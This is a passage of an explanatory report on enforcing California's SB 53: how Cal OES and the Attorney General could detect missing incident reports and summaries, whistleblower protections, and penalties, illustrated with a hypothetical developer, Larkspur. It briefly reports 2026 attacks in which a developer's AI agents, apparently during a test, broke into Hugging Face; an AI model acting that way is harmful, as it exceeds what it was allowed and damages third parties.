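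Chen arrived at least two months after 1 April, the cautious deadline for the first summaries. He is an adviser, and the announcement doesn't mention a team of reviewers. While at the University of Oxford, he co-wrote the November report with Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. The report lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the choices that will shape for years how California manages these risks.

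The Attorney General's department also needs staff. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reports that the department asked for $4.3 million to carry out its duties under SB 53, including about $250,000 a year for consultants, and planned to hire once it had the money. It may have received less. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the working group's report, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources.

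The number of filings is not public either. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all counted as large frontier developers in 2026, kept to the three-month default and had something to summarise each time, Cal OES should have received 15 summaries by 1 October. Longer schedules would reduce the number. Outsiders have little chance of knowing whether developers are complying, since even Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local).

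### How the state could notice a missing summary

A missing summary is easier to spot than a missing incident report, because summaries have due dates. Cal OES can track the dates and ask a company why nothing has arrived, but it first has to know that the company is a large frontier developer, and no register lists these developers. The company may also have had nothing to send because it assessed nothing during the period.

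Cal OES can check that explanation against what the company publishes. If Larkspur's October transparency report mentions an assessment the company finished on 3 July, before staff began using Kestrel, an earlier summary should probably have covered it. The same comparison can reveal omissions in a summary that was filed. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they see only what the company publishes.

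### How the state could notice a missing incident report

An incident report has no fixed due date, so Cal OES cannot expect one until it hears of an incident. A late report is also hard to recognise, because the form doesn't have to include the date of discovery. If Larkspur reported on 1 June an incident from 1 March, the report could be anywhere from on time to 77 days late, depending on when Larkspur discovered the incident.

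Anyone, including a victim, a contractor or an outside evaluator, can report an incident confidentially through the Cal OES portal. A victim may notice an attack before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. If Hugging Face had also reported it through the portal that day, Cal OES could have checked whether a developer later filed a matching report.

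Victims often won't know which model attacked them, or whether AI was involved at all, but they may have to report the break-in under other laws. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, while no equivalent law requires AI developers to tell the public about their models' behaviour. A breach notice could lead the Attorney General to an incident a developer had kept quiet, but only if someone traced the attack to the model.

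A covered employee, whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a missing filing to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the Act, even if the belief is wrong.

Late amendments narrowed which employees the bill's whistleblower protections cover, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. This matters less for a missing filing than for other concerns, because failing to file is a violation of law, and an older provision, section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency. That provision would protect a payroll clerk at Larkspur who told an agency that the company had hidden an incident. She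 would have much less protection if she reported a danger that broke no law.

Section 1107.1's list of recipients doesn't include journalists or Cal OES, even though Cal OES receives the filings. A covered employee who wants that section's protection should write to the Attorney General or use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, rather than rely on the Cal OES portal.

Large developers must also let employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the employee accuses. This process can be too slow for a 15-day deadline. Suppose a review team at Larkspur discovers an incident on 9 March 2027, and an engineer complains on 12 March that nobody is preparing a report. Her first update could come as late as 12 April, 19 days after the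 24 March filing deadline. A direct report to the Attorney General would be faster.

If Larkspur then fired her, she would have to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the decision. Larkspur would then need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A court can order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing protection would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can make Larkspur pay her lawyers' fees.

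News of the 2026 attacks came from the companies involved and from reporters. Public accounts like these can supply the discovery date that the form leaves out. For example, OpenAI said it identified its own agents on 20 July, so anyone can calculate a deadline from that date. But readers still can't check whether a report exists. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists independent checks among the state's November proposals. If lawmakers adopt them, outside auditors might be able to check whether a report exists.

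The Attorney General enforces the filing duties but doesn't receive the filings, so Cal OES has to confirm that a report never arrived. Nothing in the Act prevents that, since confirming that no report exists doesn't disclose one. The Attorney General can also subpoena a company's records under general state law, including internal messages that would show when staff recognised an incident and whether they discussed filing.

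### Penalties

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident or send a compliant summary faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies if it makes false statements or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company like Larkspur, which has annual revenue of $900 million, the maximum for one violation is about ten hours of revenue. The Act doesn't specify whether a late report counts as a failure to report, or whether each day of delay is a separate violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same 15-day duty, but the Act sets no fine for them. The Attorney General might try to sue one under California's general unfair competition law, which allows much smaller penalties for unlawful business practices, but nobody appears to have tested this for SB 53.
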